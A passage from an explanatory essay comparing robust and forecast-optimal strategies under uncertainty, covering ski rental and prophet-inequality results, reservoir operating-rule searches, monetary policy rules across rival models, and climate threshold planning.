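Some adaptive strategies gain a lot from very little evidence. AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimal Stopping*, give an example with three offers, of which the planner may accept one. It must decide on each offer before seeing the next. In a version with round numbers, there are two possible worlds:

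- In the ordinary world, each offer is 0 with probability 99% and 100 with probability 1%.
- In the other world, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000, each offer is 100 with probability 99% and a million with probability 1%.

A strategy that ignores past offers averages about 4. The best adaptive strategy averages about 5, because a single offer of 0 shows that the planner is in the ordinary world, where it should accept the first 100 it gets. After one or two offers of 100 and no zeros, the planner should wait for the million. A planner with perfect foresight averages about 6. The best adaptive strategy therefore closes half of the gap, and the other half remains because the planner has to accept or reject each offer before seeing the later ones.

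### Renting or buying skis

Ski rental, a standard problem in the study of algorithms that run without information about the future, illustrates the loss from committing too early or too late. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for *b*, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. Companies face a similar problem when they choose between renting cloud servers and buying machines. A skier who knew the season would last *x* days would pay the smaller of *x* and *b*.

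The break-even rule is to rent for *b* − 1 days and buy on day *b*. A skier who follows it never pays more than twice what a skier with perfect foresight would pay. If skis cost 10, for example, the worst outcome is 9 days of rent plus 10 for the skis, or 19, when a skier with perfect foresight would have paid 10.

No fixed rule can guarantee a better ratio. Any such rule comes down to one number, the day *t* on which the skier buys if the season is still going. Suppose the season ends on that same day. The skier has paid *t* − 1 + *b*, and the ratio to perfect foresight is

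(*t* − 1 + *b*)/*t* if *t* ≤ *b*, and (*t* − 1 + *b*)/*b* if *t* ≥ *b*.

The first ratio falls as *t* rises, the second rises with *t*, and they meet at *t* = *b*, where both equal 2 − 1/*b*. This calculation can be done by hand, so a faster computer cannot find a better *t*. A skier who picks the buying day at random from a suitable distribution can reduce the guaranteed ratio for average cost to *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58, which is proven to be optimal.

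A forecast can improve on these ratios. Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar (2018), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, studied a skier who gets a forecast of the season's length but doesn't know how reliable it is. Trusting the forecast completely gives a perfect result if it is right, but the loss has no limit if it is wrong, because a skier told to expect a short season may keep renting through a very long one.

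The rule has a setting λ between 0 and 1, and a lower λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is for at least *b* days, the skier buys on day λ*b*. Otherwise, the skier waits until day *b*/λ to buy. Both numbers are rounded up to a whole day. The skier pays at most 1 + λ times the cost under perfect foresight when the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that cost when it is wrong.

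Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, proved that this trade-off is the best possible. Suppose skis cost 100 to buy and 1 a day to rent, the forecast is 200 days, and a skier wants to pay at most 1.2 times the cost under perfect foresight if the forecast is right. That limit is 120, so the skier must buy by day 21. If the skier buys on day 21 and the season ends that day, they have paid 120, while renting throughout would have cost 21, a ratio of about 5.7. Buying earlier would make the worst ratio higher. As skis get more expensive, the ratio approaches 6, or 1 + 1/0.2. The short and long seasons look the same up to day 21, so more computation can't help the skier tell them apart.

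Two earlier papers had also proved this limit for fixed rules. Wei and Zhang added one for rules that use chance. If a rule never costs more than γ times perfect foresight on average, then even with a correct forecast it can't guarantee a ratio below

γ × ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)).

| Worst ratio if the forecast is wrong | Best ratio if it is right, fixed rules | Lower limit if it is right, rules using chance |
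|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.09 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

Purohit and colleagues also designed a randomized rule that essentially reaches this limit when skis are expensive. Their original guarantee was slightly too strong. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) corrected it in a later version of the paper, but the correction matters only when skis are cheap.

These results are probably the clearest support for the skeptics' position. They quantify the exact tradeoff between a forecast-optimal strategy and a robust one, and no algorithm can avoid it. But they concern the worst case, and a skier who knows the probabilities can often do much better. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) considers skis that cost 3 to buy and a season that lasts one day with probability 80% and five days with probability 20%.

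The average season is 1.8 days, so a skier who plans for the average always rents and pays 1.8 on average. The break-even rule also costs 1.8. The best rule is to rent on the first day and buy on the second, which costs 1.6, because any season that lasts past the first day is certain to be long. Perfect foresight costs 1.4. Learning the probabilities removes half of the break-even rule's excess cost over perfect foresight, and removing the other half would require knowing the season's length. The best rule protects less against the worst case, since it costs twice as much as perfect foresight in a two-day season, while the break-even rule never costs more than about 1.67 times as much.

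Finding the best rule takes one pass through the possible season lengths, so it takes little computation once the skier has the probabilities. Kim and Fan also protect the skier against wrong probabilities by keeping the buying day within a safe range. In their tests, rules that used the full probabilities usually did about 5% to 20% better under a correct forecast than rules adapted from earlier work. Both kinds of rule had the same guarantee against a wrong forecast.

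### Whether perfect foresight is a fair benchmark

These proofs measure strategies against perfect foresight, and optimists can fairly object that no forecaster has it either. For any strategy, the shortfall from it has two parts:

average shortfall from perfect foresight = shortfall from the optimum for the true probabilities + value of perfect information.

At a 90% chance of high demand, for example, the expandable plant's shortfall of 14 splits into 10 and 4. The 4 is the same for every strategy, including the forecast-optimal one, so it can't explain why a robust strategy does worse. The skeptics' proof is correct, but on its own it doesn't resolve the two sides' main disagreement.

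The names of benchmarks can hide this difference. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) compares investors with a "perfect-foresight benchmark", a hypothetical investor who knows today's expected returns but not the returns that will actually occur. Perfect foresight usually means knowing the actual returns in advance.

Computer scientists call the two benchmarks the prophet and the philosopher. The prophet sees the future, while the philosopher knows only the probabilities. *Online Matching* (2024) explains that the philosopher has enough time to compute the best strategy for those probabilities. The philosopher is therefore a good stand-in for a planner with correct probabilities and unlimited computing power.

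Even in a simple problem, the best strategy can do much worse than a prophet who knows the outcomes in advance. Suppose you can take 1 now or refuse it for a 1% chance of getting 100. Either choice averages 1. The prophet takes the 100 when it is coming and the 1 otherwise, which averages 1.99. You know every probability and have nothing left to compute, yet you average only about half as much. *Fair Prophets* (2026) restates a 1977 result that when the offers are independent and their distributions are known, the best strategy always averages at least half of what the prophet does.

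Earning only half the prophet's average is the worst case, and most problems allow better. *Prophet Inequalities* (2024) gives a sharper bound for offers between 0 and 1. If the best strategy averages *V*, the prophet averages at most 2*V* − *V*². When the best strategy averages 0.9, the prophet averages at most 0.99, so a planner that already does very well has little to gain from foresight.

AmaniHamedani and colleagues separated limits on computation from limits on information. They asked how close an algorithm can get to each benchmark when the planner doesn't know which of *K* possible worlds is the real one. Each world sets how likely different offers are. The planner knows the probability of each world and learns more about which one is real as offers arrive.

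They found that the philosopher is within reach. Their method starts with a simple rule and mixes it with another that accepts an offer if it is large enough compared with an estimate of what the planner could still hope for. The estimate comes from simulating how the offers might continue. Each round of improvement tightens the estimate and raises the guaranteed share of the philosopher's result from α to

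1/(1 + ln(1/α)).

The guarantee starts at 37% and rises to 50% after one round, 59% after two, 66% after three and about 84% after ten. Each further round needs many more simulations, but enough rounds bring the guarantee as close to 100% as the planner wants, so the optimists are right about computing in this case.

The result is very different against the prophet. With *K* possible worlds, if successive offers can have different distributions, no algorithm can guarantee more than 1/*K* of the prophet's average. AmaniHamedani and colleagues have an algorithm that guarantees half of that. With ten worlds, the best guarantee is between 5% and 10%, however much computing power the planner has. If the offers all come from the same distribution within each world, the best guarantee falls towards 37% as the number of worlds grows.

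So unlimited computing can close the gap to a forecaster with the same information and correct probabilities. Skeptics can reply that this assumes the philosopher knows how likely each world is, and nobody knows that under deep uncertainty.

A planner without that knowledge can still compare itself with the philosopher. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, distinguish regret caused by not knowing the outcome from regret caused by not knowing the true probabilities. They prefer to minimize the second kind, over every set of probabilities the planner considers plausible.

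The choice of benchmark can change the decision. Suppose the company knows only that the chance of high demand is between 60% and 90%, and it hasn't yet found the modular plant. Measured against perfect foresight, the expandable plant falls short by at most 14 on average and the large one by at most 16, so the company builds the expandable plant. Measured against the best plant for the true chance, the expandable plant falls short by up to 10 and the large one by only 5, so it builds the large one. A better search that finds the modular plant cuts the largest shortfall on this second, fairer measure from 5 to 1.6, even though the company still doesn't know the true chance.

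Fiechtner and Blanchet show that planning for the worst case can reduce profit. In one example, a newsvendor buys papers for 0.10, sells them for 2, and expects demand of about 100. The newsvendor would order about 117 papers based on past demand, but about 112 to protect against the worst plausible demand distribution. The larger order earned more under most of the normal distributions they considered plausible, and its advantage in those cases was bigger than its shortfall in the others. They also proved that finding the strategy with the smallest regret across such a set of distributions is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. More computing could therefore help a robust planner.

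Regret can also be a poor guide, even with better benchmarks. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives an example in which a company chooses a site for a delivery hub. The site with the smallest worst-case regret cost more than the site chosen by trusting the forecast, both when the forecast was right and in the worst case. The paper proposes comparing a plan with an oracle that knows the size of the forecast's error but has to guard against every error of that size. This benchmark suits modern machine-learning forecasts, which are often accurate but have no useful guarantee of accuracy.

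The planner may also be able to learn the probabilities if it faces the same problem many times. *Optimal No-Regret Learning for Repeated Prophet Inequality* (2026) gives an algorithm whose total loss compared with the best policy for the true probabilities grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. The average loss per round therefore roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. No algorithm can do much better, because the planner has to see the offers to learn how likely they are. But a planner can do better if it starts with a short list of possible probabilities that includes the correct ones. In a model of repeated investment, *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proves that the total expected regret of an investor with such a list never exceeds a constant, even compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

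Learning of this kind requires the past to resemble the future. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) constructs two histories that are identical for the first third of the days. The benchmark, which uses the whole history, chooses one action on those days in the first history and the opposite action in the second. On each of those days, the planner's losses in the two histories add up to 1 whatever it does, so over *T* days it must lose at least *T*/6 in one of them. A company that builds one plant for a market that has never existed is in an even worse position, because it has no earlier rounds to learn from.

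## What larger searches and adaptive rules have gained in water planning

Unlike that company, reservoir operators can often learn from decades of river inflow records. Researchers can run a simulated reservoir through those years, calculate what an operator with perfect foresight would have done, and see how close other strategies come. They have also run some very large searches, so their studies help show how much of the gap comes from search error.

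### How a computer finds an operating rule

An operator decides every day or every month how much water each dam releases. The simplest plan is a schedule that fixes all the releases in advance. An operating rule is an adaptive strategy that sets each release based on what the operator can observe, such as the month and the level of each reservoir.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models four dams on the Nile, in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt. Every month for 20 years, a simulated operator sees the month and the four reservoir levels, then sets how much water each dam releases. Even if each reservoir had only 100 possible levels, a table of the best releases for every combination of levels and month would need 100^4 × 12 = 1.2 billion rows.

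Direct policy search replaces the table with a formula. Analysts choose a flexible formula, and the computer looks for good values of its coefficients. A common choice adds up several "bumps":

release = sum over bumps *i* of *w*(*i*) × exp(−sum over observations *j* of [(*x*(*j*) − *c*(*i*, *j*))/*b*(*i*, *j*)]²).

Here *x*(*j*) is an observed quantity, such as a reservoir's level. A bump has its full effect when the observations match its centre *c*. The widths *b* set how quickly the effect fades with distance from the centre, and the weight *w* sets how large it is. On the Nile, each bump would need five centres, five widths and four weights (one for each dam), so a rule with six bumps would have 84 coefficients. Searching for 84 numbers is much easier than filling in 1.2 billion rows.

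The search is usually evolutionary, so the computer has to select the better rules in each generation. On the Nile, however, different countries would judge the rules differently. Egypt and Sudan both want water for irrigation, Egypt also wants its High Aswan Dam full enough to generate power, and Ethiopia wants hydropower from its own dam upstream. The search therefore keeps every rule unless another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Analysts call the remaining rules the Pareto set and leave the choice among them to people.

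To compare two such sets, researchers often use hypervolume, which measures the range of outcomes that at least one rule in the set matches or beats. Suppose two objectives are each scored from 0 to 1. If one rule in a set scores 0.9 and 0.5 and the other scores 0.6 and 0.8, the set's hypervolume is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.63. With more objectives, small shortfalls on each can add up to a large loss of hypervolume. A rule that gets 91% of the ideal result on each of four objectives covers only 0.91^4, or about 69%, of the ideal hypervolume.

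Osika and colleagues used this measure to compare evolutionary search with three reinforcement learning methods, in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards. The best of the three reached 68% of the evolutionary search's hypervolume, and the others reached 10% and 1%. All four methods used the same model of the Nile and the same observations, so the shortfall is due to search error.

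The evolutionary search used far more simulation than the learning methods. It tested 20,000 rules over the full 20 years, while each learning method had 200,000 monthly steps, enough for about 830 such simulations. But Osika and colleagues based both limits on when the results stopped improving, so longer runs of the same learning methods might not have helped much. Separate runs also produced different kinds of rules, which suggests that each run had explored too little.

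### What half a million processors gained

The largest test of computing power comes from the Lower Rio Grande Valley in southern Texas, where a growing population faces a shrinking water supply. *Many problems, many objectives* (Gaynor, 2014) describes how a town there can buy a permanent share of the water flowing into a reservoir, lease water from farmers at prices that change every month, or pay a fee in January for the right to buy water later in the year at a fixed price. The planners wanted to minimize cost, unreliability, surplus water, unused transfers and the number of leases. When the Cornell engineer Patrick Reed first attempted the problem in 2007, it took months of computing.

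Reed and Hadka (2014), in *Evolving many‐objective water management to exploit exascale computing*, split an evolutionary search among groups of processors that shared promising discoveries. They tested it on 512 to 524,288 processor cores for 20 minutes per run. Each run at the largest size did as much computing as a single core would do in about 20 years, and the whole experiment used about 2,000 years of computing time. They found that the design greatly improved both the solutions and how reliably the search found them. They also calculated that it should stay efficient on machines with millions of cores.

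So for a hard problem, the searches that planners could run a few years earlier had probably missed good strategies. Part of the gain is speed, however. A machine with 512 cores could do the work of the largest 20-minute run in about two weeks, and a town choosing its water supply for the next ten years can usually wait that long. Comparing one search with another also doesn't show how far the best strategies fall short of perfect foresight.

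Improvement levels off much earlier in some smaller problems. The evolutionary search on the Nile needed only 20,000 tests. For the polluted-lake problem that Pei and colleagues gave to ChatGPT, Bartholomew and Kwakkel's *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (2020) found 500,000 tests enough for fixed schedules and used 100,000 for adaptive rules. There are far more possible adaptive strategies than fixed ones, but a good adaptive rule can be easier to find if the search is limited to a compact formula. The formula may have only a handful of coefficients, while a fixed schedule has a separate number for every year.

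A search that has levelled off can still have missed the best strategy, because every run may have got stuck in the same place.

Planners also have to decide how to divide their computing. *Balancing Exploration, Uncertainty Representation and Computational Time in Many-Objective Reservoir Policy Optimization* examines this choice for the Lower Susquehanna River in the eastern United States, where dams serve hydropower, cities, recreation and the river's ecology. A richer description of uncertainty makes every test slower, so the computer can try fewer rules. For example, a budget of 10 million simulated years could test 100,000 rules for 100 years each, or 10,000 rules for 1,000 years each. Testing more rules for fewer years each reduces search error but increases sampling error. Coordinating the processors involves a similar trade-off, because it improves the search but leaves less time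 for tests. With a thousand times the budget, a planner could reduce both errors at once, as the optimists argue.

### Searching for robustness from the start

A search can also miss robust strategies because it tests candidates in the wrong futures. In Many-Objective Robust Decision Making, an extension of Robust Decision Making, analysts first search for strategies that do well in one reference future, then test only the winners in many others. They therefore never test a strategy that comes second in the reference future but does well everywhere else.

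Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, tried searching in several futures instead. They also used the lake problem, in which a town has to keep pollution below a damaging threshold. If *X* is this year's pollution, next year's is

*X* + town's release + natural inflow + *X*^*q*/(1 + *X*^*q*) − *bX*.

The fraction is the pollution that returns to the water from the lake bed, and *bX* is the pollution that leaves the lake. The town doesn't know *b*, *q*, the average and variability of the natural inflow, or how heavily to discount future benefits. It wants large economic benefits, low peak pollution, few abrupt changes in its releases, and as many years as possible below the threshold.

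Eker and Kwakkel ran five random strategies through 500 futures. From the 2,500 results, they kept the 206 that were in the worse half on all four objectives, then compared about 72 million groups of four to find the most varied group. They searched for fixed schedules in each of those four futures and in the reference future, and tested those schedules in 1,000 futures. The additional searches produced more varied strategies, many of which were more robust than those from the reference future on every objective except peak pollution.

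Choosing the four futures carefully gained little. When Eker and Kwakkel repeated the search with four random futures, the resulting group of strategies had as many in the better half on all four objectives as the group from the chosen futures (one each by one measure of robustness, and two each by another). Most of the benefit seems to have come from searching in more than one future.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three searches: in the reference future alone, in five futures one after another, and in 50 futures at once, with robustness across all 50 as the goal. Trindade, Reed and colleagues used the third approach in 2017 to plan water supplies for the Research Triangle in North Carolina. Bartholomew and Kwakkel applied each search to fixed schedules, to a rule that sets ten years of releases at a time, and to a rule that sets a new release every year. They then tested the resulting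 strategies in the same 10,000 futures and counted how often each met a minimum standard on each objective. The last three columns show the hypervolume of those counts, so higher numbers mean more robust strategies.

| Futures used in the search | Model tests per run, fixed schedule | Model tests per run, adaptive rules | Fixed schedule | Ten-year rule | Yearly rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 500,000 | 100,000 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.153 |
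| Five, one at a time | 2,500,000 | 500,000 | 0.064 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| Fifty together | 15,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.058 | 0.122 | 0.190 |

Searching in five futures instead of one raised the score by about 45% for fixed schedules and 41% for yearly rules. For ten-year rules, it rose fourteenfold. The lake and the town's information had stayed the same, so these gains are strong evidence that search error can be large.

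The search in 50 futures used six to ten times as much computing as the search in five, yet its hypervolume was slightly lower. Hypervolume depends partly on the number of strategies, and the five-future search returned far more of them (291 fixed schedules against 7). The strategies from the 50-future search were more consistently good. When Bartholomew and Kwakkel pooled the results of all three searches, none of these strategies was dominated by any other. For yearly rules, all 22 strategies from the 50-future search remained undominated, compared with 58 of 209 from five futures and 6 of 110 from one.

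Even 50 futures were too few in one case. In the 10,000 test futures, the ten-year rules found by searching with 50 futures allowed more pollution and damaged the lake more often than the ten-year rules found with five. Bartholomew and Kwakkel suggest that the sample of 50 probably made heavy pollution look safer than it was. A larger sample should reduce this sampling error.

The biggest difference in the table comes from monitoring the lake's condition. The yearly rules from the smallest search scored 0.153, more than twice the score of the best set of fixed schedules. A run of the largest search for fixed schedules used 15 million model tests, 150 times as many as the 100,000 in a run of the smallest search, but the extra computing could not make up for ignoring the lake's condition. The ten-year rules from the smallest search scored worse than fixed schedules, so an adaptive rule can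 also do badly if it is optimized for only one future.

### The price of robustness on the lake

These scores measure how robust the strategies are, but not how much performance they lose in exchange. To measure that loss, Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared the strategies within individual futures. A search aimed at one future shows what a planner could achieve if they knew the lake's true *b* and *q* and the other uncertain quantities, but not each year's random natural pollution. This result is close to the optimum for the true probabilities, which is the benchmark optimists and skeptics mainly disagree about.

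In the reference future, the fixed schedules from the 50-future search reached only 19% of the hypervolume of the schedules found specifically for that future. The yearly rules reached 66%, which would correspond to a shortfall of about 10% on each of the four objectives if it were spread evenly. In another future, the robust yearly rules reached only about 5% of the hypervolume from the five-future search, which had included that future. Bartholomew and Kwakkel concluded that, across all the futures they examined, adaptive rules made strategies more robust but did not reduce the performance given up for robustness.

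This is evidence against the idea that adaptive strategies can nearly match a correct forecast. But the result may be partly due to the form of the rules. A rule that responds only to the current level of pollution treats a lake that cleans itself quickly the same as one that does so slowly. A rule that also took into account how fast earlier pollution had cleared could estimate *b* and adjust the town's releases. A larger search over such rules might narrow the gap with a correct forecast, but Bartholomew and Kwakkel didn't test rules of this kind.

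Some search error also seems to remain. In one future, the fixed schedules from the 50-future search did much better than those from the five-future search (0.454 against 0.284), even though the latter included a search aimed at exactly that future. A complete search for that future would have found schedules that did at least as well there as any other fixed schedules. The researchers had judged their searches to have converged, but at least one probably missed some good schedules, even though the problem has only a one-line equation.

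### What remains when the search is exact

With a single reservoir, a computer can remove search error completely. *Exact value functions and sensitivities for energy storage by fast Legendre transforms* (Girard, 2026) calculates the lowest possible future cost for every amount of stored water, one time step at a time. An operator can use these costs to weigh the benefit of releasing water now against the value of keeping it. On a comparable storage problem with 15,000 hourly decisions, Girard's program took about 9 milliseconds, while a leading commercial solver took 0.86 seconds.

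An operator who plans only one period at a time risks leaving too little water for the next. Girard proves that planning this way loses nothing if the operator uses the true value function to value the water left at the end of each period. Any loss that remains comes from missing information about the future, so a faster computer wouldn't reduce it.

The method also gives exact answers for an operator who has a list of possible futures and must act before learning which one will occur. It calculates the cost function for each future and averages the functions. With ten futures, this takes eleven runs of the calculation and one step to combine the results. Finding the strategy with the best average across the futures takes very little computing on a problem this simple.

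That strategy depends on which futures are on the list. If all of them are fairly wet, the operator may keep too little water for a drought. The exact method also works best with a single store of water, and some problems with two stores require much more computation. Planning for four dams in three countries still requires an approximate search.

Brazil's hydropower system is a large planning problem in which forecasts seem to matter more than the remaining search error. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) compares the costs of two operating policies. Both had 50 rounds of training, the most that official Brazilian studies use, and both were tested on the same 2,000 inflow scenarios, none of them used in training. By the end of training, the calculated lower limit on cost was varying by no more than 0.1%, much less than the difference in cost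 between the policies. A stable limit doesn't prove that either policy is optimal, but the remaining search error should affect both, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

Researchers can also separate the two kinds of loss by running perfect foresight twice. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026) does this for pumps that must meet uncertain water demand while electricity prices change. One version solves the whole period at once, and the other divides it into shorter overlapping pieces to simplify the calculation. The difference between both versions' results is the loss from simplifying the search. A third policy solves the same short pieces using forecasts, and its additional shortfall is the loss from missing information. Studies that report only the total shortfall can't show which of these losses a bigger computer would reduce.

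Even with a good search, a robust strategy gives up some average performance. *InFlow* (2026) plans seasonal water storage with a method that guards against errors in the probabilities of different inflows. In a test on 3,000 simulated inflow sequences, this protection improved results in the worst cases but reduced the average. Two independent ways of calculating the value of stored water gave results with a correlation of 0.995 through the seasons, so the protection itself probably lowered the average, rather than a mistake in the search. The study also puts a limit on how much weekly information about inflows could be worth, which helps an operator decide whether to pay for it. It has not yet calibrated its model to a real reservoir system.

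### Rules that meet only simulated rivers

Most of these gains are in operating existing systems, where the operator can act again next week or next year. Bartholomew and Kwakkel doubt that the gains carry over fully to building new ones. Years can pass between deciding on a dam and finishing it, and budgets may prevent a government from acting when its rule requires it to. They tried to imitate such delays with a ten-year rule. In the table, it scores well below the yearly rule, whichever search was used.

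The tests are also limited because they usually run a strategy in the same simulator that the computer used to find it. The 10,000 lake futures contained new values of *b*, *q* and the other uncertain quantities, but all followed the same equation. If losing its fish changed how a real lake recycled pollution, none of the 10,000 futures would have included that change.

Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) make a related point about energy models in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*. A surprising result from a model may be a programming error or a consequence of its assumptions, whereas a laboratory experiment includes an observation of the real world. They also show how hard it is to choose wide enough ranges for the uncertain quantities. If a system has 250 independent, normally distributed ones, each has only about a 0.3% chance of falling more than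 three standard deviations from its average, but there is about an even chance that at least one will. Analysts who cut off every range at three standard deviations would therefore leave the real future out of their tests about half the time, however many futures they simulated.

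## What robustness across rival models costs in climate and monetary policy

The lake tests can't show what a planner loses by not knowing which equation is right, but economists who study interest rates and carbon emissions can come closer to an answer. They have several conflicting published models of the same economy or climate, and many are small enough for a computer to find a very good policy for each one. Most of the remaining loss then comes from model uncertainty rather than search error.

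The usual method has four steps:

1. Find the best policy for each model separately.
2. Run each of those policies in the other models. The results show what a planner loses by trusting the wrong model.
3. Look for one policy that does acceptably in every model.
4. In each model, compare that policy with the model's own best policy. The shortfall is the price of robustness in that model.

The benchmark in the last step is a planner who knows which model is true but can't foresee random shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil. If one of the models is right, this planner's policy is optimal under the true probabilities.

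### Interest rates in five models

Levin, Wieland and Williams (2001), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, used this method to look for a good rule for setting American interest rates. Four of their models were fitted to postwar US data, and a fifth, much smaller one was built from economic theory. The models differ mainly in how quickly output and prices respond to events. After an unexpected rise in interest rates, the effect on inflation peaks after three quarters in one fitted model and after nine in another. In the small model, inflation and output have no momentum of their own.

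The central bank in the study wants to keep inflation steady and output close to the economy's potential. The difference between actual and potential output is the output gap, and the bank tries to minimize

loss = variance of inflation + λ × variance of the output gap,

where λ is the weight it puts on output. Each rule sets this quarter's interest rate from last quarter's rate, inflation and the output gap, and it may use forecasts of the last two. The search for the best rule in each model considered only rules that kept interest rates at least as steady as a rule fitted to the Federal Reserve's past behaviour.

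The next table gives the extra loss, in percent, when λ is 1. The benchmark in each column is that model's best simple rule using only current and past data. Some numbers are negative because a rule that uses forecasts can beat this benchmark.

| Rule chosen for | True model: Fuhrer–Moore | True model: Fed staff | True model: Orphanides–Wieland | True model: Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrer–Moore | −1 | 9 | 41 | 11 |
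| Fed staff | 9 | −7 | 5 | 0 |
| Orphanides–Wieland | 29 | −4 | −3 | 3 |
| Taylor | 42 | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| Lowest average loss in all five | 7 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

A bank that relies on the Taylor model when the Fuhrer–Moore model is true has a loss 42% above the benchmark. With the compromise rule in the last row, the loss is at most 15% above the benchmark in these four models and 23% above it in the small one. The loss is made up of variances, so a 20% higher loss means swings in inflation and output that are only about 10% wider.

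The rule chosen for the Fed staff model seems to do better than the compromise rule in three of the four columns, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. Each figure compares a rule with the best simple rule that moves interest rates by the same amount, so a rule chosen for one model isn't penalized for moving them too much in another. The compromise rule had to stay within the limit on interest-rate movements in all five models, and it also had to work in the small model.

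The shortfall from each model's full optimum is probably not much larger than the shortfall measured against simple rules. In earlier work, Levin and colleagues found that rules responding to many variables do only slightly better than simple ones. They also cite a small model from other researchers in which two simple rules came within 2% of the full optimum. Using forecasts cut the loss by no more than 10% in the four fitted models.

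They ended up recommending a rule that fits on one line:

interest rate = last quarter's rate + 0.4 × (forecast inflation over the coming year − target) + 0.4 × output gap.

With λ at 1/3 or 1, this rule's performance penalty is between 0 and 20% in all five models. If the bank puts much more weight on output (λ = 3), the penalty rises to 48% in the Fed staff model. The researchers chose the rule by giving the five models equal weight, but it should suit banks with different beliefs about the models because it does fairly well in each.

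The result is much worse for a central bank that cares only about inflation. The best compromise rule then produces a loss 1% or less above the optimum in three models, 42% above it in the Orphanides–Wieland model and 139% above it in the small one. The search covered only three coefficients, so a faster computer would hardly change these numbers. A more complicated rule might improve on them, for example by estimating from new data which model is right, but the study covered only rules that never change.

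### Flat optima

The compromise is often cheap because of the shape of the loss near its lowest point. Suppose a policy has a single setting *x*, and a model's best setting is *x*\*. If the loss changes smoothly, then near the best setting

extra loss ≈ *k* × (*x* − *x*\*)²,

where *k* measures how sharply the loss rises. Now suppose two models have the same *k* and their best settings are a distance *d* apart. Using one model's best setting in the other costs *kd*². The setting halfway between them costs *k*(*d*/2)² in each, which is only a quarter as much. If trusting the wrong model would raise the loss by 16%, the compromise raises it by 4% whichever model is true.

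A flat optimum also gives the planner many policies that do nearly as well as the best one, and some of them will do much better than others if the model is wrong. In the Fuhrer–Moore model with λ at 1/3, for example, the best forecast-based rule beats the benchmark by 1%, while a rule that ignores the output gap and responds only to forecast inflation and last quarter's rate falls short by 2%. A bank that trusted this model could reasonably choose either, perhaps preferring the second because it is easier to explain. In the other three fitted models, the first rule falls short of the benchmark by 5%, 27% and 12%, while the second can destabilize the economy in all three.

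Economists call the second rule's failure multiple equilibria. The rule doesn't determine what people should expect, so inflation and output can swing just because people expect them to. Levin and colleagues treat this as an arbitrarily large loss. The risk grows when a central bank reacts strongly to forecasts of the distant future, and it shrinks when the bank also responds to the current output gap and changes its interest rate gradually. Eight of ten forecast-based rules they took from earlier research had multiple equilibria in at least one of the five models. One of the eight, which reacts very strongly to inflation forecasts almost four years ahead, had them in all five.

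Computers can list the policies that come close to the best in one model and test them all in the others, and the planner gives up very little by choosing one that works in all of them. But the example also shows that a policy close to the optimum in one model may be nearly disastrous in another.

### Unknown thresholds

The formula for a smooth optimum fails when a small step can cause a large, permanent loss. For example, a town might earn 1 for each unit of pollution it releases into a lake. If the release exceeds a threshold, the lake collapses and the town loses 50. The threshold is 6 units in one model and 10 in another.

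| Release | Payoff, threshold at 6 | Payoff, threshold at 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | −42 | 8 | 48 |
| 10 | −40 | 10 | 46 |

Here the halfway setting is the worst of the three. The robust choice is to release 6, which gives up 40% of the best payoff if the lake can tolerate 10.

The forecast-optimal choice depends heavily on the probability of the lower threshold, which the town may have no good way to estimate. Releasing 10 has the higher expected payoff as long as that probability is below 8%. If forecasters correctly put it at 5%, releasing 10 averages 7.5, which is 1.5 more than the robust choice. If the true probability is 20%, releasing 10 averages 0 and the robust choice is better by 6.

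The town can do better by finding a new kind of option, but not by searching harder among possible releases. Suppose an engineer designs a treatment plant that costs 1 and lets the lake tolerate 10 units whichever model is right. The town then earns 9 in either case, and its largest regret falls from 4 to 1.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied a simulated lake whose threshold and response to pollution were poorly understood. They compared maximizing expected utility with the precautionary principle and with three approaches to robustness. One trades some of the best possible performance for less sensitivity to assumptions, another looks for acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. Similar strategies ranked as most robust under all three. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies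 may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and the planner has a rich enough set of options. The second condition supports optimism about computing, because a larger search can add options like the treatment plant.

According to *The Lake Problem*, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock found in 2003 that people who maximize expected utility can make a lake collapse periodically when they are uncertain about its threshold.

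### The price of insurance against a climate threshold

Climate policy has similar thresholds. In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) defined robustness as giving up a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. They used DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the world economy, and added the possibility that warming shuts down a major circulation of the Atlantic Ocean. The shutdown would be irreversible and would do lasting economic damage, averaging 1.5% of world output but possibly far more. Because ocean models disagree about whether warming can cause a shutdown, the researchers gave each possibility a 50% chance. Combining these two possibilities with eleven values for each of three other uncertain quantities produced 2,662 equally likely futures.

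They then looked for the emissions policy with the highest value of

β × (average utility) + (1 − β) × (average utility in the worst 1% of futures).

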